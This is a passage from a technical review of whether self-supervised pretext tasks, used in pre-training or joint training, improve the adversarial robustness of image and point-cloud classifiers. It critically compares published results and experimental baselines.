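The methods described so far finish the self-supervised task before the network learns to classify, and fine-tuning can then overwrite what it learned. Joint training avoids this by keeping the self-supervised loss throughout adversarial training. In the direct comparisons on CIFAR-10, joint training gave higher robust accuracy under PGD than pre-training did. On point clouds, it usually gave lower robust accuracy than pre-training, and for one network it was worse than using no self-supervision.

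### Rotation prediction as a second loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added a second head to an image classifier and trained it to predict rotations. Their loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r\in\{0°,\,90°,\,180°,\,270°\}} L_{\text{rotation}}\big(R_r(x'),\, r\big)$$

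where x′ is an adversarial example made from the upright image, R_r rotates it by r degrees, and λ is 0.5. For each update, ten steps of PGD perturb the upright image to raise both losses. The classification head then labels the upright adversarial example, while the rotation head sees it in all four orientations. At test time the attacker targets only the classification loss, since nobody needs the rotation head any more.

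The idea behind rotation prediction is that a network may be able to recognise a zebra from texture alone, but needs some information about shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, adding rotation prediction to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. Both robust accuracies stayed the same when the attack used 100 steps instead of 20. The gain in robust accuracy grew with the budget, and a test with a gradient-free attack showed no sign that the defence was masking gradients.

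The benefit was much smaller with TRADES, a stronger defence, where adding rotation prediction raised robust accuracy by only 1.22 points. The same figures imply that TRADES alone was about 6.6 points better than standard adversarial training, a larger gain than rotation prediction had added to standard adversarial training.

### Whether to attack the rotated images

In 2021, Kucer and colleagues tested variants of the method. They gave a ResNet-18 two versions of each batch, one upright for classification and one randomly rotated for rotation prediction, and varied what the attacker did to the rotated copies. They trained the networks against attacks with a budget of 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy under 20-step PGD at several test budgets.

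| Rotated copies | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.46 | 66.98 | 44.69 | 34.60 |
| Left clean | 86.59 | 68.71 | 44.51 | 33.89 |
| Attacked through the classification loss | 86.24 | 68.96 | 45.77 | 35.54 |
| Attacked through both losses | 84.61 | 68.61 | 48.11 | 38.76 |

Clean rotated copies helped against small perturbations and hurt against large ones, with the crossover between 7/255 and 8/255. This is probably because the rotation loss on clean copies rewards features that describe clean images well. Those features still work when an attacker has barely changed the image, but the rotation loss doesn't penalise features that a larger perturbation can disrupt. Kucer and colleagues found that giving the rotation loss more weight increased both the gain at small perturbations and the loss at large ones, which fits this explanation.

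The losses at 8/255 and 10/255 are small enough to be noise, but the pattern is clearer under an ℓ2 budget. When the training budget was 0.5, clean rotated copies raised accuracy slightly at a test budget of 0.25, from 78.52% to 78.78%, but lowered it from 64.46% to 62.17% at 0.5 and from 34.05% to 28.80% at 1.0.

Attacking through both losses gave the largest gain at 8/255, 3.42 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.85 points. The upright and rotated copies are separate inputs, so PGD in effect attacks each one through its own loss. Kucer and colleagues compare this to ensemble adversarial training, because the network has to withstand attacks on two objectives. Replacing rotation with a jigsaw task gave 47.57%, so rotation isn't essential.

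Hendrycks and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the attack. Robustness was about the same when they aimed it only at the classification loss, so they credited the rotation loss itself. However, their rotation head still trained on rotated adversarial examples in that test. The second variant from Kucer and colleagues is the closest to this test, but it is unclear whether its rotated copies were adversarial. The published pseudocode computes the classification loss only on upright images, so if they ran it as written, the rotated copies received only the random noise that starts the attack. Both sets of results would then be consistent with the rotation head needing to train on adversarial examples.

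The classifier, however, does better without rotated images. When Kucer and colleagues had it label them too, its clean accuracy fell from 85.46% to 74.9% and its robust accuracy from 44.69% to 36.60%.

### Joint training against pre-training on images

Kucer and colleagues also combined the two approaches by starting joint training from the pre-trained weights. Robust accuracy was 47.37% after ℓ2 pre-training and 47.16% after ℓ∞ pre-training. Both results were higher than the 45.91% that adversarial pre-training on rotations had reached at best, but lower than the 48.11% from joint training from random weights with both losses attacked. Pre-training therefore did not improve robust accuracy once the rotation loss was part of adversarial training.

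Chen and colleagues compared adversarial pre-training on rotations with the joint method of Hendrycks and colleagues. The pre-trained network was 0.74 points less robust under PGD but 1.97 points more accurate on clean images. It was also 1.03 to 6.53 points more robust to the 12 attacks not used in training. Part of that advantage may come from its higher clean accuracy, since a weak attack leaves most correct answers intact, but a two-point lead is probably too small to explain the largest gains. The 0.74-point deficit under PGD comes from a single comparison and could easily be noise. These results favour pre-training for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

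In *GAT*, Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reran both methods on CIFAR-10 and found that neither helped. Plain adversarial training gave 39.09% robust accuracy, joint training 36.50% and pre-training 27.30%. These figures deserve little weight. The baseline is eight points below the one Chen and colleagues reported for the same kind of network, even though GAT's attack had half as many steps. The joint-training result also matches, in both clean and robust accuracy, a result elsewhere in the paper for a network whose extra task was to tell vehicles from animals, so it may not be a result for rotation prediction.

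Guided Adversarial Training adjusts the weight of each loss automatically during training. The self-supervised rotation and jigsaw tasks did badly in it. With rotation, robust accuracy was 36.13% and clean accuracy fell from 74.49% to 56.51%. With jigsaw, robust accuracy was 32.95% and clean accuracy fell to 43.99%. The classifier has to label the rotated or scrambled images, an approach that had also failed for Kucer and colleagues. An autoencoding task, which leaves the image unchanged, raised robust accuracy to 42.23% and clean accuracy to 85.11%.

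Attacking both tasks at once lowered robust accuracy here, to 24.80% with rotation and 17.20% with jigsaw. A single perturbation had to raise both losses within one budget, unlike in the experiments of Kucer and colleagues, so the classifier probably trained against a weaker attack.

Joint training did help pre-trained networks. Adding the jigsaw task after pre-training raised robust accuracy from 27.30% to 35.47%, and adding rotation raised it to 33.78%, with clean accuracy near 88% in both cases. Kucer and colleagues had asked the reverse question, whether pre-training improves joint training, so the two findings are compatible. But these pre-trained networks were still less robust than networks given plain adversarial training without pre-training.

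Stronger attacks cast more doubt on the rotation task in this form. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 13.82%, compared with 27.01% for plain adversarial training. The jigsaw network scored 29.63% under AutoAttack but only 23.00% under AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. A combined attack can't be weaker than one of its parts, so the two tests must have used different settings or one figure is wrong. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues had earlier warned in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* that adding auxiliary tasks blindly gives a false sense of robustness.

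The results with fewer labelled images are erratic too. With 10% of the training set, rotation raised robust accuracy from 12.46% to 39.2% and jigsaw to 32.14%. With 50%, rotation lowered it from 33.69% to 16.63% and jigsaw to 23.79%.

Self-supervision can also be used after training. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) uses reconstruction, label consistency and contrastive tasks to repair attacked images before classification. Such a defence can be added to an existing model, so it isn't a direct alternative to pre-training or joint training.

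### Joint training on point clouds

Sun and colleagues trained their three point-cloud networks jointly on classification and a pretext task. The attacker perturbed only the objects used for classification, as in the first variant from Kucer and colleagues. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two or three versions of each task.

| Dataset | Network | No pretext task | Joint rotation | Joint jigsaw | Joint autoencoding |
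|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 37.9 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 43.5 |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| ModelNet40 | PCT | 49.1 | 43.6 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 23.7 | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.2 |
| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 30.9 | 37.5 | 38.7 | 35.4 |
| ScanObjectNN | PCT | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| ModelNet10 | PointNet | 79.7 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| ModelNet10 | DGCNN | 86.3 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 86.5 |
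| ModelNet10 | PCT | 80.0 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 80.1 |

Joint training helped PointNet on ModelNet40 and DGCNN on ScanObjectNN and made little difference in most other cases, but it hurt PCT substantially. PCT's worst result on ModelNet40, from a jigsaw with 64 cubes, was 40.9%, 8.2 points below adversarial training alone.

Standard pre-training is the fairest comparison for joint training, because both leave the pretext inputs unattacked and take about the same computation. Each adversarial update needs seven passes through the network for the attack and one to update the weights. Joint training adds one pass per update for the pretext task, while standard pre-training uses one pass per update in a separate stage of the same length. There are 63 pairs of jointly trained and standard pre-trained networks with the same task, dataset and architecture. The pre-trained network was more robust in 49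 pairs, the jointly trained network in 12, and two pairs were tied.

On ModelNet40, pre-training did better than joint training in all 21 comparisons. The main exception was DGCNN on ScanObjectNN, where joint training did better in five of seven. With a 27-cube jigsaw, for example, joint training scored 38.9%, compared with 33.8% after standard pre-training. Adversarial jigsaw pre-training scored higher, at 41.3%, but took nearly twice as much computation.

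### The coordinate-shift explanation

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference from images to the form of the input. Shuffling an image's tiles moves pixels without changing their values, and a convolutional filter responds to them as before except near tile edges. A point-cloud network takes positions as its input, so scrambling a cloud changes the input values. Sun and colleagues argue that having to handle both scrambled and intact clouds at once interferes with robust classification. In PCT, attention lets every displaced point affect every other, which would make the problem worse.

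The autoencoding results support this. Autoencoding uses the object in its original position, and it never changed PCT's robust accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Its inputs were unattacked too, so the lack of an attack can't by itself explain the damage from rotation and jigsaw. Autoencoding isn't a perfect control, though, because the Chamfer distance and cross-entropy have different scales, so setting λ to 1 for both doesn't give the tasks equal influence.

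PointNet fits this explanation less well. It processes the raw coordinates of each point separately, so displaced coordinates should harm it at least as much as they harm DGCNN, which also uses the differences between neighbouring points. Yet PointNet gained more from joint rotation and jigsaw than from joint autoencoding on ModelNet40, as did DGCNN on ScanObjectNN. Displaced coordinates therefore can't be harmful in general, and the evidence that they harm models that use attention comes from a single transformer.

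Experiments without attacks are also evidence against a general distraction effect. In *Joint Supervised and Self-Supervised Learning for 3D Real-World Challenges*, Alliegro, Boscaini and Tommasi (2020) trained networks to classify objects and solve a 27-cube jigsaw at the same time. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 88.65% to 89.71%, averaged over three runs. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, it rose from 62.56% to 65.20%. Joint training did better in eight of their ten comparisons across two networks. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, joint training harmed PCT's robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy, which stayed between 88.9% and 90.2% on ModelNet40 with rotation and jigsaw, against 89.7% without them.

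*What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021) reports that a joint jigsaw task also lowered accuracy on ordinary image classification, and uses rotation for that reason. However, Kucer and colleagues gained almost three points of robust accuracy from joint jigsaw training, with attacks on both tasks.

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022) argue in *PointCAT* that the strong alterations used in contrastive learning leave the meaning of an image intact but can change that of a point cloud, which has few points and little redundancy. Their method therefore keeps each object in place and trains a second network to add small, damaging noise. A contrastive loss then pulls together the features of clean and noisy objects from the same class. They report better robustness than standard adversarial training and TRADES, so an additional loss during adversarial training can work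 on point clouds. However, their loss is not self-supervised, because it uses class labels.

The weight of the pretext task may also explain PCT's losses. A network that assigns equal probability to n answers has a cross-entropy of ln n. At the start of training, the weighted rotation loss of Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore about 0.3 times the classification loss on CIFAR-10. For Sun and colleagues' jigsaw on ModelNet40, the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on the number of cubes. Kucer and colleagues found that a heavier loss on unattacked inputs does more harm at large attack budgets. A smaller weight might therefore have prevented PCT's losses, but Sun and colleagues report only λ = 1.

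### An experiment to settle the timing

No published comparison varies the timing of self-supervision while holding everything else fixed. A decisive one would train the same networks on images and point clouds with no pretext task, with pre-training, with joint training, and with pre-training followed by joint training. It would test each use of the pretext task on both clean and attacked inputs, because that choice changed the result for Kucer and colleagues. Every network should get the same number of passes, including those for the attacks, and the experimenters should tune λ for each on separate validation data. They should evaluate the networks at several attack budgets, with AutoAttack and with attacks not used in training, and use enough random seeds to detect differences of about a point.

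Two more versions of joint training on PCT would test the coordinate-shift explanation. The first would attack the scrambled objects through the jigsaw loss. If PCT's robustness then recovered, the clean pretext inputs would be the main cause of the drop. The second would leave those inputs clean but measure each point's coordinates from the centre of its own cube, for both classification and the jigsaw, so that scrambling no longer changed them. This version would need its own baseline, because local coordinates hide where each cube belongs and make both tasks harder. If joint training no longer reduced robustness relative to that baseline, Sun and colleagues' explanation would have much stronger support.

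## The case against self-supervised pre-training

Self-supervised pre-training faces two objections. One is that it does not make a network robust by itself, so a defender still has to do adversarial training. The other is that pre-training with human labels is a better starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. Experiments on images strongly support the first objection. The evidence for the second is less settled, partly because researchers have tested far more label-trained networks than self-supervised ones.

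### Self-supervised encoders under attack

Chen and colleagues' pre-trained networks had 0% robust accuracy after standard fine-tuning, but none of those networks had learned from labels during pre-training. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared self-supervised and supervised pre-training directly in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders and one that had learned from labels. All eight had trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, without adversarial examples.

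The self-supervised methods differ in how they stop the encoder from giving every image the same features. SimCLR and MoCoV3 are contrastive, so they push the features of different images apart. BYOL and DINO train one network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. SwAV sorts images into clusters, while Barlow Twins and VICReg discourage features that duplicate one another.

Çağatan and colleagues used 34 attacks. Eighteen make a new perturbation for each image, and the other 16 add a single "universal" perturbation to every image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the "attacked" columns average all 34 attacks. The transfer results are averages over nine smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10 and collections of aircraft, flowers and pets. Training on these datasets used only clean images, for both the frozen and the fine-tuned encoders.

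| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | Frozen transfer: clean | Frozen transfer: attacked | Fine-tuned transfer: clean | Fine-tuned transfer: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 76.1 | 34.5 | 74.6 | 31.2 | 88.1 | 47.6 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 | 40.3 | 88.6 | 51.7 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 78.7 | 36.6 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 79.9 | 37.7 | 88.8 | 47.8 |
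| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 80.3 | 37.8 | 88.8 | 48.1 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 80.7 | 35.6 | 88.3 | 47.7 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 79.2 | 32.4 | 88.5 | 46.6 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 73.1 | 33.0 | 87.0 | 45.4 |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust on ImageNet. Their figures support something weaker, since four of the seven scored above the label-trained encoder under attack and three scored below it. The advantage was clearer when they froze the encoders and moved to new datasets. All seven then came out ahead, by five points on average, although six of them also had higher clean accuracy. Fine-tuning cut the average lead to about half a point. (The fine-tuned averages are hard to check, because the detailed results for three of the datasets repeat the same block of figures.)

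These averages make every encoder look more robust than it is, because they include weak attacks and a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. One of the 34 attacks changes a single pixel, and it lowered each encoder's ImageNet accuracy by less than three points. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 1, the eight encoders scored between 0.18% and 1.50% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with frozen encoders, the same attack reduced all eight from at least 91% to between 0% and 0.03%. The paper doesn't give a unit for this budget, but it is probably one brightness step out of 255, since a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could turn any image into any other. That would be an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

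At a quarter of that budget, the encoders kept some accuracy under PGD, but their ranking depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, MoCoV3, VICReg and Barlow Twins kept about 42%, compared with 35% for the supervised encoder and 26% for DINO, SwAV and SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder did best, at 36.9%.

The one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 also distort the averages. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 1 increased the accuracy of all seven self-supervised encoders; SwAV's rose from 19.4% to 47.5%. An attacker with a larger budget can still make any smaller change, so the attacks missed more damaging changes that the budget allowed. The label-trained encoder's accuracy fell from 42.8% to 29.7%, as expected, so this flaw favours the self-supervised encoders.

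Self-supervision did best against universal perturbations, which add the same change to every image. On ImageNet, the label-trained encoder averaged 38.0% accuracy under these attacks, and the self-supervised encoders averaged between 37.8% and 47.8%. The differences between encoders also persisted through fine-tuning better than they did for attacks made separately for each image. The proportion of accuracy each encoder lost on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its loss after fine-tuning on the other datasets, compared with 0.12 for per-image attacks. Pre-training may therefore have a lasting effect on which universal perturbations work against a network, even if it offers little protection from an attacker who can target each image.

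The method and the architecture mattered at least as much as the absence of labels. The first version of MoCo averaged 17.4% under the 34 attacks, compared with 40.5% for the third version, MoCoV3. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size raised DINO's average from 34.2% to 41.7% but lowered MoCoV3's from 40.5% to 28.5%. The ranking also did not carry over to other tasks. When Çağatan and colleagues used the frozen encoders to label the pixels of everyday scenes, attacks removed between 73% and 78% of every network's score.

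*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026), a more recent test of ordinary fine-tuning, adds little evidence. It attacked three networks that had learned from ImageNet labels and included no self-supervised network for comparison. The attacks were also unreliable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a one-step attack cut the smallest network's accuracy to 10.22%, while PGD, an iterative attack, never cut it below 69.62%. Athalye and colleagues had listed one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones as a warning sign.

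The CIFAR-10 results have a second problem. A ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 92.44% never scored above 51.15% under random noise, even at the smallest noise budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise that faint should have almost no effect on accuracy. A fault in the test, such as different preprocessing for clean and noisy images, probably caused much of the drop.

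The point-cloud results are consistent with those from the stronger attacks on images. The four multimodal models that Luo and colleagues tested scored no more than 3.5% under PGD.

### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., September 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255, for a network never trained on adversarial examples. The method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, combines an unusual encoder called AKOrN with a self-supervised task.

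AKOrN represents an image with many small oscillators, each of which is a vector of length one. At every step, an oscillator turns under its own rotation, the influence of the image and the pull of its neighbours:

$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_i + \gamma\big[\Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\big(y_i + \textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}\,x_j\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here xᵢ is the oscillator, Ωᵢ its own rotation, yᵢ the input from the image, and Jᵢⱼ a learned weight for the pull of oscillator j. Proj removes the part of the pull that points along xᵢ, γ is the step size, and Π rescales the result to length one. Suppose a two-dimensional oscillator points to (1, 0), has no rotation and is subject to a total pull of (0.5, 0.5). Proj keeps only (0, 0.5), so with γ = 1 the oscillator moves to (1, 0.5), which Π rescales to about (0.89, 0.45). Habibi and colleagues expect a perturbation that disturbs only some oscillators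 to do less damage, because neighbouring oscillators pull the disturbed ones back.

The self-supervised task, X-PhiNet, makes two altered views of each image. The encoder and a small extra network learn to predict the features of one view from the other, and a further network learns to recover the features of the unaltered image. Unlike contrastive learning, the task doesn't push different images apart. Pre-training takes 400 epochs, followed by 400 epochs of standard fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues also tested each component without the other:

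| Encoder | Predictive pre-training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 82.04 | 0.17 |
| AKOrN | No | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| AKOrN | Yes | 86.81 | 76.63 |

Predictive pre-training did not improve the ResNet-50's robustness, so the claim doesn't contradict the results for ordinary encoders. Most of AKOrN's measured robustness comes from its architecture, and pre-training added 11.65 points.

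How much we can trust these figures depends on the attack. AKOrN's oscillators start in random positions, so Habibi and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 20 starts and used the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, which runs only the two forms of PGD. Separate tests gave 76.10% under ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, and 81.81% under Square Attack.

A transfer attack did better than any of these. Adversarial examples made against an ordinary ResNet-50 cut the pre-trained AKOrN's accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker who can use the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so the main attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that 76.63% is not a worst case. The true worst-case accuracy is probably below even 70.59%, since an attacker could try both methods on every image.

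The transfer attack also reduces the apparent benefit of pre-training. AKOrN without pre-training scored 67.05% on the transferred examples, higher than its AutoAttack result, as expected. If we take the lower of the two results for each network, pre-training added 5.61 points, about half the original gain.

The robustness is also sensitive to the model's settings. When Habibi and colleagues gave each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, with the same pre-training, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They conjecture that oscillators in two dimensions have to agree so closely that an attacker can't move one feature independently, while four dimensions allow it. Using five update steps per block instead of three lowered robust accuracy to 54.05% and clean accuracy to 65.36%.

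The choice of self-supervised task also matters. In preliminary runs with 400 epochs of pre-training, SimSiam, a related predictive method, gave 74.80%, but BYOL gave only 46.15%, well below AKOrN without pre-training. Predicting one view from another is evidently not enough to make even this encoder more robust.

If the result holds under stronger attacks, it will matter mainly because the model needed so little computation to train. Habibi and colleagues estimate that it took 358 times less than the adversarially trained model that scores 73.71% on CIFAR-10. They also trained a version whose oscillators start in fixed positions. An adaptive attack on that version would test the architecture better, because random starting positions would not obscure the gradients that the attack needs.

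### Labels as a better starting point

Most defenders would still use adversarial fine-tuning, so they need to know which pre-trained network to start from. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the broadest comparison, with 40 pre-trained networks. Of these, 26 were trained on clean images with labels, five were adversarially trained with labels, and only four used self-supervision on images alone. Three were trained to match images with captions, as CLIP is, and two combined caption matching with labels.

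The benchmark covers six small datasets of everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images. It fine-tunes every network with both standard adversarial training and TRADES, on three schedules: all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for five epochs, and only a linear layer for 50 epochs. The training attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The tests use clean images, common corruptions such as blur and snow, and AutoAttack with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes.

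After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the top three places in the main ranking went to networks pre-trained with labels. The ranking, calculated separately for each fine-tuning schedule, compares 80 combinations of network and training loss on 30 tests, which cover six datasets under five conditions. A combination gets one point for every other combination it beats on each test, so the highest possible score is 2,370. First place went to a large ConvNeXt pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, an expanded version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned with TRADES. It scored 2,281 points, with an average accuracy of 66%. The networks in second and third place mix convolution with attention.

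Adversarial pre-training ranked highest when fine-tuning had less opportunity to change the network. Networks with adversarial pre-training took the top three places both after five epochs of full fine-tuning and when only a linear layer was trained. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth. But the best average accuracy was only about 41% after five epochs and 43% with a linear layer, compared with 66% after 50 epochs. The five networks that filled the top-three places all used labels in pre-training, so their success supports adversarial pre-training but doesn't show that it works without labels.

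The ranking provides much less evidence about self-supervised pre-training than about pre-training with labels, because it includes only four self-supervised networks and 26 label-trained ones. Even if the two kinds of pre-training were equally good, and each of the 30 networks had the same chance of coming first, a label-trained network would come first 87% of the time.

The self-supervised networks also gained the most from size. Their score rose by 80% between the medium networks, with 25 to 30 million weights, and the large ones, with 80 to 90 million. The corresponding gain was 43% for ordinary pre-training with labels and 12% for adversarial pre-training. The benchmark calculates these rates relative to the average of the two scores:

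$$\frac{\text{large} - \text{medium}}{(\text{large} + \text{medium})/2}$$

A gain of 80% therefore means that the large networks scored about 2.3 times as high as the medium ones, compared with about 1.5 times for pre-training with labels. Even larger self-supervised networks might catch up. But a high gain can also come from a poor score at medium size, and an average over so few networks depends heavily on which methods and architectures are in each group.

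The results for caption matching are stronger evidence for self-supervised pre-training. A ConvNeXt of the same size as the winner, pre-trained on images and captions, came fourth in the ranking and second in total accuracy. Caption matching also had the best average of any type of pre-training after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, though that average covers only three networks. Caption matching counts as self-supervision in the benchmark because nobody assigned the images to classes. However, people wrote the captions, which often name the object in the picture, so the results don't show that images alone are enough.

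An earlier comparison, Hua, Gu and colleagues' *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024), was less favourable to caption matching. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites it as evidence that pre-training with labels, with or without attacks, often works better. Hua and colleagues used attention-based networks, with one learning rate for both the pre-trained network and the new classification layer. The newer benchmark tuned the two rates separately, and the caption-trained network that came fourth in it is convolutional. The value of a starting point therefore seems to depend on the architecture and perhaps on how carefully researchers choose the fine-tuning settings.

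The choice of datasets may favour supervised pre-training too. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network trained on its labels has already learned some of the distinctions needed for the pets dataset. Two of the five test conditions involve no attacker, so a network can rank highly partly through its accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

Earlier experiments favour self-supervised pre-training when supervised pre-training brings no extra labelled data. On CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues' label-trained encoder scored about three points lower than ACL under AutoAttack after full adversarial fine-tuning. Both encoders were fine-tuned with the same CIFAR-10 labels, so pre-training on those labels added little new information. On ImageNet-1K, Xu and colleagues' small vision transformer also did about two points better when it started from a masked autoencoder than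 from ordinary training with labels.

Labels may therefore help mainly by adding information that the fine-tuning data lack. The ConvNeXt that won the benchmark was trained on thousands of labeled categories before being fine-tuned on a few small datasets, while the four self-supervised networks had no comparable source of human knowledge. To separate the effect of labels from that of more data, researchers would have to pre-train the same architecture on the same images with and without labels, then adversarially fine-tune both versions on a new dataset. The eight ResNet-50 encoders that Çağatan and colleagues attacked nearly meet these conditions because they were pre-trained on the same images, but their training recipes differ and none was adversarially fine-tuned in that comparison.

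## Whether the pretext task causes the gain

Pre-training adds training time as well as a pretext task, and researchers often report the best of several pre-trained versions of a network. A poorly tuned baseline or a weak attack could also make the gain look larger than it is. On point clouds, lucky runs explain little of the gain. Weak attacks are a more serious problem because they may have missed most of the adversarial examples for two of the three networks.

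### Extra training

Sun and colleagues pre-trained each network for 250 epochs and fine-tuned it for another 250, but they report no baseline with 500 epochs of adversarial training. The baseline for standard pre-training would need only about 31 extra epochs of adversarial training to match the computation, because an adversarial update takes eight passes through the network and a standard update takes one. Adversarial pre-training doubles the total computation, so its baseline would need all 500 epochs.

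The amount of computation spent on pre-training does not seem to explain the gain. On ModelNet40, adversarial pre-training took eight times as much computation as standard pre-training but gave lower average robust accuracy for PointNet and DGCNN. The task also mattered when the number of epochs was the same. For DGCNN, standard jigsaw pre-training added at least three points, while standard autoencoding added at most slightly more than one.

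PointNet's gain depended much less on the pretext task. Every version of standard pre-training with rotation, jigsaw or autoencoding raised PointNet's robust accuracy by at least ten points, and contrastive pre-training raised it by nine. That suggests a cause common to all the tasks. One candidate is the restart of the learning rate, which falls to a thousandth of its starting value during pre-training and returns to that value for fine-tuning. A baseline trained for longer would need the same restart to be a fair comparison.

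In their image experiments, Chen and colleagues also report no baseline with equal computation, and their epoch counts cover only fine-tuning. They scheduled each run for 100 epochs and selected a checkpoint by clean accuracy. The counts therefore seem to show when the selected checkpoint appeared (45 to 60 epochs for pre-trained networks and 99 for the baseline) rather than how long each run lasted.

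Standard rotation pre-training would save 54 epochs of adversarial training for someone who stopped at that point. With a ten-step attack, each of those epochs takes eleven passes per image, so pre-training without an attack could run for up to 594 epochs without raising total compute. Adversarial rotation pre-training would save 53 epochs, but because it uses the same attack, it could run for only 53 epochs before total compute rose.

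Selecting by clean accuracy could also have exaggerated the gain in robustness. Networks often overfit late in adversarial training, so robust accuracy on new images falls while clean accuracy keeps rising. The baseline's selected version came from epoch 99 and may have been past its most robust point, while the pre-trained versions came from much earlier in their runs. Comparing the networks at their most robust epochs would remove this possible advantage, but Chen and colleagues don't do this in their main results.

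Fan and colleagues came closest to testing a longer baseline in their experiments on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained one encoder with labels, then adversarially fine-tuned it with the same labels, so it trained on the final task twice. It still scored about three points below ACL under PGD, but ACL was pre-trained for 1,000 epochs, so this comparison didn't equalise computation either.

### Tuning the baseline

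Sun and colleagues tuned their baselines before testing any pretext task. The table compares the gain from that tuning with the gains from the 14 pre-training settings, in percentage points of robust accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Network | Tuning the baseline | Lowest of 14 settings | Average of 14 settings | Highest of 14 settings | Highest setting, rerun with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
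| PointNet | 4.3 | 4.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| DGCNN | 3.3 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| PCT | 4.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

For DGCNN, Sun and colleagues describe only one change, to the learning-rate schedule. They replaced a smooth decline with three sudden drops, and this helped about twice as much as the average pre-training setting. Only PointNet gained clearly more from pre-training than from tuning.

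All the pre-trained networks benefited from the same tuning, so the tuning doesn't explain the gains in the table. But it shows how much ordinary choices can change the baseline. If a first round of tuning added three to five points, another might add one or two, which is all that pre-training usually added for DGCNN and PCT. Sun and colleagues tried 14 pre-training settings for each network but don't say how many baselines they tried.

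PointNet's baseline was also unstable. Sun and colleagues found that removing the two sub-networks that transform the whole cloud raised its average robust accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9%, which accounted for most of its improvement. Even after that change, its results varied enough between seeds that a better starting point could still have helped considerably.

The gain on images shrank when the baseline was stronger. Adversarial Selfie pre-training added 0.47 points to Jiang and colleagues' TRADES baseline, compared with 3.83 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Jiang and colleagues also used a smaller network, which may partly explain the difference, since Kucer and colleagues found a small effect using that network with ordinary adversarial training.

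### The best of 14 settings

The highest of 14 results overstates the benefit for two reasons. First, part of its lead is luck. If all 14 settings were equally good and results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would still be about 1.7 points above the average. Second, users can't count on getting the highest result unless they know which task to choose.

Luck had little effect on the results. When Sun and colleagues reran the highest setting with five seeds, average robust accuracy was only 0.3 points below the original result for PointNet and PCT and 0.5 points below it for DGCNN. It is unclear whether they also repeated the pre-training for each seed. If they repeated only the fine-tuning, the reruns could not show whether the original pre-training run was unusually lucky.

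The results as a whole support a smaller but more general benefit. Robust accuracy after pre-training ranged from 42.1% to 52.1% for PointNet, from 61.8% to 67.4% for DGCNN and from 49.5% to 51.3% for PCT. All 14 settings beat the baseline for PointNet and PCT, and 12 of the 14 did for DGCNN.

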